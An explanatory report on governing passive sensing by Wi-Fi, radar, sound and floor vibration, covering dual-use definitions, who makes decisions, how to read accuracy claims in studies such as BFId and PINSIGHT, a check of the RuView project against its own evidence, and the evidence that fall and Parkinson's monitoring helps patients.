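# Governing machine learning that senses people through sound, radio and vibration

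## What passive sensing is and where decisions about it are made

Passive sensing means inferring facts about people from the sounds, radio waves and vibrations they give off or disturb, without requiring them to carry a device or do anything. These facts include whether anyone is in a room, what a person is doing and, under some conditions, who the person is. Wi-Fi sensing, now the most common form in homes, uses the changes people cause in ordinary Wi-Fi signals.

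In November 2026 Sony's Chinese subsidiary presented a Wi-Fi fall detector in Shanghai. According to 快科技's *索尼全球首发养老黑科技！不靠摄像头 Wi-Fi信号即可检测老人跌倒* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the system consists of a Wi-Fi transmitter, a receiver and a processor. It takes no pictures, and it raises an alarm on the spot or on a carer's phone when someone falls. Sony intends it for care institutions and private homes, including bedrooms and bathrooms, and a pilot in Shanghai is still testing its accuracy. Outsiders can also use Wi-Fi to detect people indoors. In *Lend Me Your Beam*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) could usually tell from 20 metres outside a building whether anyone was inside, using only messages that the Wi-Fi devices indoors were already sending. They name burglars and stalkers among the people who might try this.

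Sony's system is a dedicated kit, not an ordinary router, but both systems work because a person alters the radio waves in a room by moving or even just breathing. A modern router that alerted a care home to a fall could also let an outsider learn that someone is at home, unless its maker took precautions.

Wi-Fi fall detection is at an early commercial stage, while simple motion detection is much further along. In 2024, MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* found no commercially viable Wi-Fi device for detecting falls or monitoring breathing. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the vendor Origin, reports that over 10 million routers and 100 million smart bulbs run the company's technology. Comcast, the American internet provider, has since added motion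 alerts to its own routers, which Schneier (2026) noted with some alarm in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*.

### How the three signals carry information

The most familiar way to sense people is through sound. A microphone records the changes in air pressure made by a speaking voice, a footstep or a struck key. According to *DECKER* (2026), a study of keyboard eavesdropping, earlier work established that the noise of keystrokes is enough for a listener to infer the characters typed. The microphones in laptops, phones and earbuds can pick up this noise. A microphone left on to recognise household activities will also record what people say, so *RARR* (2025), a study of activity recognition, treats audible sound as a privacy problem in the home and uses vibration instead.

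Radio sensing can work even when a person makes no noise. Rodrigues (2026), in *Your WiFi is watching you*, explains that human bodies absorb and reflect Wi-Fi frequencies particularly well because they are mostly water. A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver by many routes at once, some direct and some by way of walls and furniture. Somebody walking through the room blocks a few of these routes and creates others, which changes the combined signal at the receiver. A person standing still may still be detected because, as *The Paradigm of Massive Wireless Human Sensing* (2025) points out, breathing moves the chest. Shorter waves resolve more detail, while longer ones cover more ground. MIT Technology Review gives wavelengths of two or five inches for most Wi-Fi and five millimetres for the radar chip in Google's bedside sleep monitor. Encrypting the network's traffic does not prevent sensing,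 because encryption protects the content of a message and does not change how the wave carrying it bounces off a body.

Each footfall sends a pulse of vibration through the floor that an attached sensor can register. *Personalized Emotion Detection from Floor Vibrations Induced by Footsteps* (2025) describes how the time between pulses gives the walker's step rate and the difference in energy between successive pulses reflects stride length. Dong and Noh (2025), in *Continual Person Identification using Footstep-Induced Floor Vibrations on Heterogeneous Floor Structures*, try to recognise people from these vibrations, and stress how much the data vary with the floor and with a person's own gait.

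The three signals can also carry the same information. Speech makes nearby objects vibrate, and *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) surveys work that recovered speech from these vibrations with motion sensors, high-speed cameras, laser scanners and radio. A conversation can therefore be captured in a room with no microphone, which anyone drafting a rule about "audio recording" should take into account.

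### What machine learning adds

A dip in a radio signal has to be interpreted before it can show whether a person fell or a cat walked past. Basic statistics can be enough to answer the simplest question, whether something in the room has changed. Youssef, Mah and Agrawala (2007), in *Challenges*, detected one person moving about a small test area without any trained model of human behaviour. More detailed questions depend on a relationship between signal and person that nobody knows how to specify by hand, so researchers use machine learning to estimate it from examples. They record people while noting what was true at the time, adjust a model until its output matches those notes (the labels), and then apply it to recordings that have no labels. For instance, Iannizzotto, Lo Bello and Nucita (2023), in *Improving BLE-Based Passive Human Sensing with Deep Learning*, noted when people entered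 and left a laboratory and trained a model to tell from Bluetooth signals whether the room was occupied.

The labels in the training data largely determine what the system is for. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, recorded 197 people walking through a Wi-Fi field and labelled each walk with the person's identity, so their model identifies who is walking. Similar recordings labelled by a physician might train a model to detect an unsteady gait. Conversely, recordings collected for a medical purpose can train an identification system once somebody attaches identities to them. Todt and colleagues chose not to post their data openly online because of this kind of reuse, citing inferences that nobody has yet thought of. A reviewer should therefore ask what else a dataset could be used for, as well as why it was collected.

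The learned link is also only as good as the recordings used to train the model, so a model can work well in the room where those recordings were made and badly in the flat next door.

### What "passive" describes

The word "passive" causes confusion because different groups apply it to different things. Youssef and colleagues introduced "device-free passive" localization for tracking people who carry no device and take no active part, so there the word describes the person. Engineers often apply it to the equipment instead. In *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025), sensing is passive if the monitoring device uses existing traffic and active if a transmitter sends packets specifically for sensing. Rodrigues reports another usage from computer security, in which a passive attacker receives signals without entering the victim's network.

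Sensing is passive when the person being sensed carries no device and does nothing to take part, whether or not the sensor emits a signal. Microphones, floor sensors and receivers that record other people's Wi-Fi traffic only listen, while radar and ultrasound sensors emit a signal and examine what comes back. A suitable instrument can in principle find an emitter, and radio emitters fall under spectrum rules, whereas a device that only listens gives an inspector little to detect. The difference changes almost nothing for the person in the room. MIT Technology Review describes a radar device that measures heart rates from above hospital beds and, in Kentucky, in jail cells. The device emits constantly, but this is still passive sensing because the patient or prisoner wears no device and does nothing. Tracking somebody through the phone in their pocket is not passive sensing, even if they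 never agreed to it, because they are carrying the device used to track them.

### CSI and BFI

Wi-Fi equipment must constantly measure its own radio channel to correct for what walls and people do to the signal. Two of those measurements appear often in the sensing literature.

Channel state information (CSI) is a Wi-Fi receiver's measurement of how a signal changed on its way from the transmitter. The receiver compares a known pattern at the start of a transmission with what arrived. This gives one complex number for each pair of sending and receiving antennas in each narrow frequency band, expressing how much the wave weakened and how far its phase shifted. A link with four antennas at one end, two at the other and 234 frequency bands yields 4 × 2 × 234 = 1,872 numbers per measurement, which together give a detailed picture of the room. But CSI normally stays inside the network chip, and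 extracting it requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few chips.

Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a report that a Wi-Fi device sends to the router about the radio channel between them. Routers since Wi-Fi 5 can aim their transmissions at a particular phone or laptop, but to do so they must know how the signal arrives there. The device measures its channel state information (CSI), compresses it and sends the summary back over the air, unencrypted.

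BFI is easier to obtain than CSI mainly because devices broadcast it. Todt and colleagues estimate that under 6% of deployed Wi-Fi devices can release CSI, while over half supported BFI in 2023. Xiao and colleagues put BFI support at 73% among devices that follow Wi-Fi 5 or a later standard. Distance also protects a household less than it does with CSI. A wall blurs a radio measurement taken from outside, but a BFI report is a digital message that arrives intact if it arrives at all. One receiver within range can collect the reports of every device on the network. Although the reports are compressed, Todt and colleagues identified people more accurately from BFI than from CSI. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a primer on Wi-Fi sensing, lists the unencrypted reports among the technology's unsolved privacy problems.

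### Two meanings of "dual use"

In export law, dual use describes goods, software and technology fit for both civil and military or other controlled ends. An item needs an export licence if it appears on a legal control list. Unlisted items can also need one because of their expected use or user, under what is called a catch-all control. In research ethics, dual use means able to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. There is no comparable list, so somebody has to judge whether research fits that description.

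"Dual use" can mean either "export-controlled" or "open to misuse", and writing whichever of these is meant avoids most of the confusion. For example, a university's export officer might find no entry on the control list that matches a Wi-Fi identification project and report that the work is "not dual use". An ethics committee could easily read this as an assurance that nobody can misuse it. Yet Todt and colleagues, whose method runs on ordinary hardware, themselves describe an oppressive state using it to recognise people who had walked to a protest. Conversely, a programme chair who calls their paper "dual use" because of that scenario may lead them to believe that they need a government licence. A radar built to monitor newborns' breathing can need a licence because of its technical performance, even if nobody on the ethics committee saw anything to worry about.

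### Who decides, and what they can still change

A sensing method passes through roughly five decisions between the first idea and its use on people. Their order is approximate. Emailing unpublished code to a colleague abroad can count as an export long before anyone submits a paper, and standards groups start work before the research is finished.

The first decision is study approval, made by the ethics committee that oversees research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). At this stage almost everything is still open, including whom the researchers record, what participants are told, which labels are collected and who may later have the data. Approval, disclosure and consent to sharing are hard to add after the recording. The ethics commission of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology approved the recordings by Todt and colleagues. The information sheet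 stated that the study would capture biometric data. Participants chose separately whether to allow sharing with other scientists, and 181 of the 197 agreed.

The authors decide what to publish, and programme chairs or journal editors then decide whether to accept it. They can publish a finding without releasing everything others would need to repeat it, though they can no longer change what was recorded, and whatever the paper prints will stay public. Todt and colleagues published their results and give data to researchers on request. *DECKER* puts part of its recordings online and offers the rest for academic research only. Both arrangements are close to gated release, in which data, code or models go only to applicants who pass a check and accept conditions.

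Standards bodies, chip makers, router makers and internet providers decide what the equipment does. They can encrypt the feedback, keep sensing off until a user turns it on, or keep the data inside the home. In the opinion piece *Can Sensing Be Safe?* (2025), Amazon scientist Agrawal asks designers to collect minimal data, give clear notice, get real consent and provide an off switch. Whether anyone acts on such requests depends partly on whose job it is. A member of the group writing the Wi-Fi sensing standard told MIT Technology Review that members had raised privacy but concluded it was outside their mandate. The standard came out in 2025 (James, Tom's Hardware), and changes get more expensive with every router sold.

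With exports, the company or university sending the item makes the first assessment, and a national licensing authority decides the cases that need a licence. The authority can refuse a licence or attach conditions about the buyer and the purpose. It has little control over a method that has already been published or a feature that ships in consumer routers worldwide.

The remaining decisions are about use. Lawmakers, regulators and courts set the limits, and within them whoever controls the equipment decides how to use it. That may be a care home, an employer, a landlord or a relative, who can also decide who has access to the results and how long to keep them. MIT Technology Review describes Emily Nikolich, 96, whose son followed her daily movements, with her permission, through five small Wi-Fi disks in her home. The disks registered anyone's movement near them, so they would also have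 detected a visiting nurse. The nurse would have been a bystander, a person who is sensed but is neither the user nor a consenting participant. Information can also reach more people than the household expects. The terms on Xfinity's page for Comcast's motion feature let the company, subject to applicable law, give the information to third parties in a law-enforcement investigation without further notice to the customer. Visitors have even less information than the buyer of a router, who, according to Rodrigues, has no way of knowing whether it can sense people because manufacturers do not have to disclose it.

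## Finding out what a system can reveal about people

In the Karlsruhe identification study, BFId, Todt and colleagues trained a model on about 32 walks by each of 161 people. They then tested it on about eight more walks by each of the same people, recorded in the same room during the same visit, and it identified the right person 99.5% of the time. When the general technology press picked up the study in August 2026, TechRadar's *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission* and Uko (2026), in *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*, both presented the result as near-perfect recognition by everyday equipment. A reader of either headline would expect a router to identify almost anyone who walks past, which the experiment did not test.

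A reviewer can and should rewrite any headline accuracy this way before discussing benefits or dangers. The rewrite requires four facts: what the system infers, what score blind guessing would get, how the test recordings differed from the training recordings, and what the system does with data from someone new. If a paper omits any of these, the reviewer should ask the authors for it, because readers can't interpret the headline accuracy without it.

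### From presence to speech

The least intrusive inference is that somebody is there, which Xiao and colleagues showed radio can reveal even from outside a building. A person asleep on a sofa disturbs radio waves by breathing, but may make no sound that a microphone across the room can pick up, and takes no steps for a floor sensor to register. A "nobody home" result from a microphone or floor sensor therefore means only that it detected no noise or footsteps. Judging a system that uses any of these signals requires knowing both how often it missed someone and how often it reported someone in an empty room, because a device that always outputs "occupied" never misses anyone.

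Counting people is harder. Todt and colleagues list a 2024 system that estimates crowd size from BFI, but ordinary Wi-Fi is poorly suited to separating people who stand close together. According to *Path to Diversity*, it resolves distance only to the metre level, its small antenna arrays blur neighbours together, and a single link has blind spots for some directions of movement. A microphone undercounts quiet people, and a floor sensor has to separate overlapping footsteps. An average counting error hides most of these problems, because being off by one matters a great deal with two people in a flat and hardly at all with forty in a hall, so it is more useful to ask for the error at each headcount.

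Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a strong recent result for recognising activity by radio in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*. Their system recognised what people were doing from BFI with 90.2% accuracy, or 91.1% after further training. It chose among twelve activities, mostly gym exercises such as squatting, lunging and side-kicking. The list did not include falling, cooking or taking medicine.

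The paper compares the 90% with two baselines. Always guessing the most common activity scored 10.7%, so the signal certainly carries information. But the system still scored 82.3% when the researchers left the main part of the model untrained, with random settings, which suggests that these twelve exercises are fairly easy to tell apart in this arrangement. For body outlines, the system improved less on simple guessing. Its estimated silhouettes overlapped the reference ones by 70.6%, while using the same average silhouette every time, with no sensor, scored 65.6%.

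A system that uses a microphone can recognise only activities that make a noise. Sound and vibration systems otherwise need the same scrutiny as radio systems, because a system tested on a short list of very different activities will score highly whatever sensor it uses. It is worth asking what the system does with an activity that is not on its list.

Breathing and heartbeat come next because they bear on health, sleep and stress. Todt and colleagues list BFI systems from 2022 and 2024 that estimate breathing rate, and Zhang and colleagues cite another from 2024 that tracks several people's breathing at once. The heart moves the chest far less than the lungs do, so good results for breathing don't show that a system can measure heart rate. The figure to look for is the error against a medical reference device, in breaths or beats per minute, including periods when the person moved. The same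 applies to a sensor that detects vibration through a bed and to a microphone that picks up breath sounds.

Identifying people is more intrusive still, because it lets whoever holds the data attach everything else to a particular person. BFId provides the fullest evidence that radio sensing can do this. Voices identify speakers, so any system that records sound needs review as a possible identification system, whatever its makers built it for. For footsteps, it matters which floors the test covered, because Dong and Noh stress the variation between floors.

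Speech and typed text are the most intrusive things a system can reveal, since they include passwords, diagnoses and whatever else people share in confidence. A reviewer can assume that a microphone that is switched on can record speech, without seeing an accuracy figure. If a system recovers speech from the vibrations of nearby objects, the reviewer does need an accuracy figure, along with the distance, the object and the background noise in the test. The reviewer also needs to know what the system was asked to do, because picking the right word from a short list is much easier than transcribing a conversation. If a system works out text from the sound of typing, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether it was tested on the same keyboard and typist it learned from.

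Radio can pick up typing too. In *PINSIGHT*, Kortz, Paar and colleagues (2026) studied six-digit PINs entered on a phone. In a room absent from the training data, their model's 100 best guesses included the correct PIN 88% of the time. That is a large leak, given the million possible PINs, although a phone that locks after a few wrong attempts would block most of those guesses. A robot typed the PINs, and the figure drops steeply when conditions other than the room change.

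### The Karlsruhe study

Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people, with an average age of 23, from a student panel in November 2024. In sessions of up to an hour, each person walked through a Wi-Fi field in five ways: normally, faster, with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Four receiving positions recorded BFI and CSI at the same time. Technical failures left usable BFI for 161 people and usable CSI for 170, so the 99.5% figure is based on fewer people than the 197 recorded, the number in TechRadar's headline.

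With the same simple model, BFI gave 99.5% and CSI 82.4%. The researchers had expected the opposite, because compression discards detail and BFI arrives less often. They suggest that the compression may also remove noise. CSI can yield more than 82.4%, since an existing method designed for it did better than the researchers' own model on the same recordings.

A reported accuracy for identifying people is close to meaningless without the number of people the system had to tell apart. In the researchers' survey of earlier CSI work, only one system tried to distinguish more than 50 people, and it reached 80% with 100. One early method had a published accuracy of 88.9% on six people. When it was rebuilt and tested on groups of six from the Karlsruhe recordings, it averaged 69%, and it did much worse with larger groups.

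The abstract's claim of high accuracy "across different walking styles and perspectives" is easy to misread, because walking styles and perspectives were tested differently. For walking styles, the researchers trained on normal walks only and tested on the others, which does measure whether identification transfers to new styles. BFI still identified people reliably, with somewhat lower accuracy for fast walking and the turnstile. CSI accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% for the backpack and the crate, and to around 10% for fast walking and the turnstile.

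When the researchers trained and tested on the same receiving position, identification worked at all four positions, even one in the neighbouring room. When they trained on the main position and tested on the others, accuracy fell below 5%. The one partial exception was a pair of positions at the same spot but different heights, where training on the lower and testing on the higher gave just over 25% with BFI. A model trained at one spot was therefore nearly useless at another, although random guessing among the 161 people would have scored only 0.6%.

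High scores of this kind can come from a quirk of the recording session, for instance if the equipment drifts during the day and the model learns the time instead of the person. To check, the researchers recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant and had the model name someone anyway. Its two best guesses included the person who had just left or was about to enter only 2.34% of the time, against about 1.2% for blind guessing. This is good evidence that the model was not recognising sessions, but the test can't separate a person's gait from their shoes and clothes, because the empty room contained neither.

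BFId is also a closed-set identification study, meaning that the model must choose from a fixed list of 161 known people, even when the person walking is a stranger. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not test people from outside the training data. They also leave open how robust the method is over the long term and how moving objects and other nearby Wi-Fi networks affect it.

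In the researchers' protest scenario, the equipment is in a café along the route and could stay there, so the failure across positions would not prevent this use. The study showed for the first time that BFI contains enough information to distinguish 161 people under good conditions. But it did not test whether the system could recognise people on another day, in other clothes or among strangers, all of which the protest scenario would require.

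### New rooms, moved equipment and new people

Sensing researchers have long known that models fail in new settings. A 2023 paper reported that WiKI-Eve, an attack that infers PINs from Wi-Fi signals, had largely overcome this problem. The correct six-digit PIN was among its 100 best guesses in over 75% of cases, even with a new room, user or phone.

Kortz and colleagues tried to reproduce it and could not. The public code contained neither the model nor the data, and the developers did not answer their questions. So they built the strongest version they could and gave it a much harder test, in which a robot arm with an artificial hand typed 172,800 PINs in 16 rooms. Because the robot types the same way every time, any drop in accuracy has to come from the surroundings or the equipment.

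A new room did little harm on the whole, though the 88% is an average and the system succeeded only around 60% of the time in the smallest room. Moving the router to a position that was not in the training data cut success to about 46%. When the researchers tried twelve other phones, the system succeeded less than 10% of the time on nine of them and about 70% of the time on one. Even on a second phone of the same model as the original, it succeeded only around 40% of the time.

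Their explanation helps in judging other studies. The radio signal combines reflections from the room with reflections from the hand. Furniture and walls affect the first kind, and a model can learn to ignore those changes. Moving the router even a few centimetres changes how the hand itself appears in the signal, so what the model learned about each digit no longer applies. The researchers mapped how strongly the hand affected the signal at points across the phone, and compared the maps from before and after moving the router. The correlation between them was 0.95 after a move of one centimetre, 0.56 after five and 0.13 after fifteen.

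Kortz and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the danger, which they say is limited to fixed setups such as payment terminals. The test was a best case for the attacker, because the robot typed more regularly than people do and the researchers gave the model the exact timing of every keystroke. The 88% figure therefore does not estimate how often the attack would work on a real person.

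Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise activities when the room or the person was not in its training data, with encouraging results. Accuracy was between 86.6% and 87.8% in new rooms and averaged 87.2% for new people, compared with 90.2% overall. But the study had only eight people and three rooms (two laboratories and a corridor). The researchers laid out the equipment the same way in each room, so they tested the kind of change that the PIN study found easy, but not a change of layout, which it found hard. They also never changed the room and the person at the same time, as installing a system in a stranger's home would.

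The three studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But moving the equipment made performance much worse in both studies that tested it, while changing the room had little effect in both studies that tested that. When authors write that a system "generalises to unseen environments", a reviewer should check whether they moved the router. The corresponding change might be a different floor or sensor position for footsteps, and a different keyboard, desk or microphone position for keystrokes.

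### Questions to ask of any result

The answers for these three studies show how much a single percentage can leave out.

| Question | Todt and colleagues: identity from BFI | Kortz and colleagues: typed PINs | Zhang and colleagues: activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the headline result? | 99.5% | 88% within 100 guesses | 90.2% |
| How many people? | 161 | None; a robot typed | 8 |
| What would guessing score? | 0.6% | 0.01% | 10.7% |
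| Did it work in a new room? | Not tested | 88% | About 87% |
| Did it work with the equipment moved? | Below 5% in most tests, just over 25% at best | About 46% | Not tested |
| Did it work on a later day? | Not tested | No separate test | No separate test |
| Did it work for people outside the training data? | Not tested | Not applicable | About 87% |
| Who or what was excluded? | Baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heeled shoes; 36 people without usable BFI | The variation in human typing | Falls and most household activities |

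Whether a system still works on a later day is the question researchers most easily leave untested by accident. Zhang and colleagues collected data over four months but divided the recordings at random between training and testing, so recordings from the same week could end up in both sets. A proper test trains the system on earlier recordings and holds back later ones for testing.

Exclusions can raise or lower a system's measured accuracy. Todt and colleagues point out that banning loose clothing made each person's gait easier to record, which may have raised accuracy. It also made the participants look more alike, which may have lowered it. Argument alone can't settle which effect was larger, so a reviewer should include the exclusion when describing what the system can do, in this case by saying that the result was shown only for students in close-fitting clothes. A reviewer should treat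 recordings dropped after they were made the same way, and ask how many were dropped and why.

Asking for the worst result alongside the average is also worthwhile. The average for new rooms in the PIN study hides one room at 60%, and an average over new phones would hide both the nine near-failures and the one success. Someone assessing a danger will care most about the phone at 70%, but a product assessment should focus on where the product fails.

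### Why 99.5% accuracy does not mean 0.5% false alarms

The last step is to work out what an accuracy figure would mean with realistic numbers of people. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people walk past a sensor and the operator is looking for five of them. The system recognises all five and wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else.

The number of false alerts is 9,995 × 0.005, or about 50. There are 5 true ones. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

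5 ÷ (5 + 50) ≈ 9%.

Ten of every eleven people the system flags are the wrong person, even with a false-alert rate of only 0.5%, because the people being sought are so rare. At a rate of 0.05%, about half the alerts would be right, and at 5%, about 1% would be. If the operator were looking for 5,000 of the 10,000 people, almost every alert would be right at 0.5%.

The calculation needs a false-match rate, meaning how often the system wrongly matches a stranger to someone on the list. BFId's 99.5% accuracy can't supply that rate, because its test contained no strangers. The remaining 0.5% is the share of walks by known people that the model attributed to a different known person. As built, the model would match every one of the 10,000 passers-by to somebody on its list, because it has no "no match" output.

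A working system would need a threshold below which it reports no match. A strict threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people being sought, and a lenient one does the reverse. A vendor or researcher who claims that a system can find particular people in a crowd should therefore report both error rates at the same threshold, measured on strangers as well as on known people. Without those rates, nobody knows how many alerts would be wrong, and the number could be higher or lower than in the example.

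### A popular project checked against its evidence

WiFi DensePose, an open-source project now called RuView, has attracted more attention than most sensing projects. An earlier description on Trendshift's *ruvnet/wifi-densepose* page described it as "production-ready" and capable of "real-time full-body tracking through walls" with ordinary mesh routers. By 3 March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, 25,039 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

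The name comes from the paper *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, 2022). Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that Wi-Fi can support detailed estimates of body position if the model learns from labels made with cameras. But the paper's results were obtained with its own equipment and model, and using the name doesn't show that a project can match them.

CNX Software's *RuView project leverages ESP32 nodes for WiFi-based presence detection, pose estimation* (2026) reports that a critic called the project a scam early that year. The critic had found that the code filled several variables with random numbers, and that the project offered no trained model, no dataset and no code for evaluating results. CNX Software checked one of the files and found the random numbers gone. Its reviewer thought some claims were probably "over the top" and could not find a video demonstration on YouTube, but saw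 nothing to suggest that the project was completely useless.

The best evidence about what the software can do now comes from the project itself. RuView's main page has withdrawn an earlier claim of "100% presence" detection because the figure came from a recording that did not include both an occupied and an empty room. A program that gave the same answer every time could have scored 100%.

The replacement figure, 82.3%, is what the project calls "temporal-triplet accuracy", which also does not measure detection. Tests of this type take three moments in a recording and check whether the model treats the two that are close in time as more like each other than like the third. A model could do well on such a test and still be bad at telling whether anyone is home. Yet the project's table of results lists the 82.3% under presence detection. RuView's model card on the model-sharing site Hugging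 Face has not been corrected and still describes the presence detector as having "100% accuracy".

RuView is best known for body tracking, which is also where the gap is widest. In a test on 217 samples, its model for live use placed 3.0% of body points within the chosen tolerance, against the project's target of at least 35%. The live software doesn't use that model yet and instead returns a fixed, centred skeleton with a confidence of zero.

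The project reports 82.7% for another model, tested on a public collection of recordings. That test divided the recordings at random, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. For people the model had not seen, the project's summary gives about 64%. The project acknowledges that neither figure applies to the cheap single-antenna sensor that most users would buy. It tells readers that any advertisement of live body tracking must state that the model is a first attempt, below target and not yet connected.

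That candour appears some way down a page that still opens with claims of detecting people, breathing and heart rate "through walls". The entry for through-wall sensing gives a range of up to about five metres but no detection rate. For breathing and heart rate, the page gives 6 to 30 breaths and 40 to 120 beats a minute, which are the values the software can output, not measures of its accuracy. A catalogue of add-on modules includes detectors for concealed weapons, seizures and emotions, and lists each module's file size and difficulty but not its accuracy. The project is more careful about recognising individuals, and reports that breathing and heartbeat signals alone could not separate two people.

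The stronger claim has reached people who advise governments. An entry in the OECD's *AI-Powered WiFi Systems Enable Through-Wall Human Detection, Raising Privacy and Surveillance Concerns* names WiFi DensePose among projects that can detect people's poses and movements through walls. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, classes the technology as a hazard and reports no harm so far. A lawmaker who relied on it would believe that anyone can already download software that tracks bodies through walls, but in the project's own test, its live model missed 97% of body points.

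## Judging the safety and accessibility benefits

An accurate sensing system does not necessarily help anyone. A fall alarm is useless if nobody responds to it, and it adds little in a room where a nurse would have heard the fall anyway. Anyone judging a claimed benefit therefore needs to know who is better off, by how much, and what would have happened without the system. They also need to know whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a trial with the intended users or routine use, because a system that does well in a laboratory can do badly in the other two settings.

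A committee can ask a sponsor for evidence that a device benefits residents, for example that those who fall now get help within ten minutes instead of an hour. A detection rate, such as 93% of falls, describes only how the device performs.

### Falls

*HOMER* (2026), a study of radar in the home, cites an estimate of 842,000 deaths from falls worldwide in 2023, 71% of them among people aged 60 and over. Much of the harm comes after the fall, when a person living alone cannot get up. Lying on the floor for a long time can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia.

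The right measure of a fall alarm is how quickly help arrives, because the alarm goes off only after a fall. A bed-exit alarm warns a nurse that a patient is getting up, which might prevent a fall, so the number of falls is the right measure for it. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review of hospitals and long-term care, includes nine studies that counted falls. Only one found a significant reduction, of 1.6 falls a month on average. The review concludes that current evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. That is a serious problem for a product sold to prevent falls, but we can infer little from it about whether an alarm shortens the wait for help.

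A later study on a hospital ward in Basel found a more encouraging result for radar. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compared a ceiling radar with the usual pressure mat beside the bed in 119 patients. The rate of falls linked to leaving the bed was 11.5 per 1,000 patient days with the radar (12 falls) and 22.6 with the mat (17 falls). The radar also gave fewer warnings, a median of 6 a day against 8, and nurses spent a median of 16 minutes a day in the room after warnings, against 23 with the mat.

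Eichenbrenner and colleagues write that falls were three to four times as common with the mat. That figure comes from a statistical model's odds ratios, whereas the raw rates differ by a factor of about two. Because there were so few falls, the model's estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 1.25 to 11.27. Patients went to whichever room had a free bed rather than being assigned at random, and the nurses, who had helped develop the radar system, knew which system they were using.

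The mat is also a weak baseline. It covers only a patch of floor in front of the bed, and patients can trip on it. An earlier review that the researchers cite found 19% more falls among older inpatients with bed or chair sensors of this older kind. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a hospital using mats would do better with radar, but it can't show how radar compares with a camera or with no alarm. Of the 49 falls on the ward, 20 happened in bathrooms, corridors and other places that neither bed alarm covered.

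Automatic detectors can miss many real falls. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) used a depth camera, which measures distance as well as recording an image, to monitor residents of a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's and related diseases. Reviewers who watched the video found 74 falls by six residents. The automatic system caught 39 of them, and staff had recorded 21. After a software update, the system caught 23 of 34 falls among different residents, and staff recorded 10.

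Only 42% of the alerts in that later phase were for real falls, which implies a false alarm in each room about every four or five days. A care home might well accept that to learn of twice as many falls. The results come from a camera and six people, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate for radar or Wi-Fi, but they do show how incomplete staff records can be. A home that installs a good detector may see its recorded falls go up because it now finds more of them, and the detector would then look like a failure in an evaluation that relies on incident reports. The Basel researchers avoided this problem by using the same fall detector in every room and checking events with a thermal camera.

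Laboratory figures look much better. In *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar*, a small radar system detected 13 of 14 falls with no false alarms. With so few falls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 99%, and nobody has validated the system with older people or in real homes. Frail people cannot safely stage hard falls, as *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) points out, so many radar detectors are trained on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins. Such data include few slow collapses or faints. Wearables often have the same weakness. One device in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a scoping review, scored 100% on 35 simulated falls by seven people. It would be unfair to compare one technology's laboratory score with the other's record on a ward.

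A false-alarm percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system makes a decision. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a thermal fall detector, notes that a 2% rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day, and reports a rate of 0.00126% in its own long-term test. At that lower rate, a household would get a false alarm about every 55 days if the system made one decision a minute, or about one a day if it made one every second. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per room per week.

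### Parkinson's disease, sleep and breathing

A person with Parkinson's may walk well an hour after taking medication and badly just before the next dose. A neurologist who sees them a few times a year can easily miss this variation. In *Monitoring gait at home with radio waves in Parkinson’s disease*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a radio device to measure the walking speed of 50 people at home for up to a year. According to MIT News' *In-home wireless device tracks disease progression in Parkinson’s patients*, the walking speed of the 34 participants with Parkinson's declined almost twice as fast as that of the others. Speed at home tracked the progression of the disease more sensitively than the standard clinical rating scale and also captured the effects of medication.

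That is good evidence for the measurement. Patients benefit if doctors then use it to treat them better, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Motor and non-motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease*, a review of treatment, finds "limited or inconsistent" evidence that digital monitoring devices, including wearables, add clinical value. Drug developers may benefit sooner. Katabi, the senior researcher on the home study, told MIT News that such measurements could make trials smaller and shorter. If helping drug trials is the main purpose, the consent form should say so.

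Radar and cameras also detect different aspects of walking. *Passive sensing of gait and medication-related fluctuations in Parkinson's disease* (Yun, Hadjipanayi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 patients who walked four metres in a laboratory furnished as a home, once with their medication working and once as it wore off. The radar detected the change in stride length, while the camera narrowly failed to do so after statistical correction. But the camera, like doctors' ratings, gave some indication of whether one side of the body was worse affected, and the single radar gave none. A clinic that cares about this asymmetry would lose information by choosing radar.

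*Using objective measures of physical activity, sleep, and breathing for disease profiling* (Boukhechba, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month study by Johnson & Johnson of healthy volunteers and people with lupus or Sjögren's disease, both autoimmune diseases. Seventy of the 99 participants had a radio sensor in the bedroom. People with lupus slept worse and breathed faster than the healthy volunteers. But many of the measurements from the bedroom sensor and a wrist device correlated only weakly with the symptoms that participants recorded in their diaries. The sensor may pick up something that patients don't notice, or something that doesn't much affect them, and we can't tell which from correlations alone.

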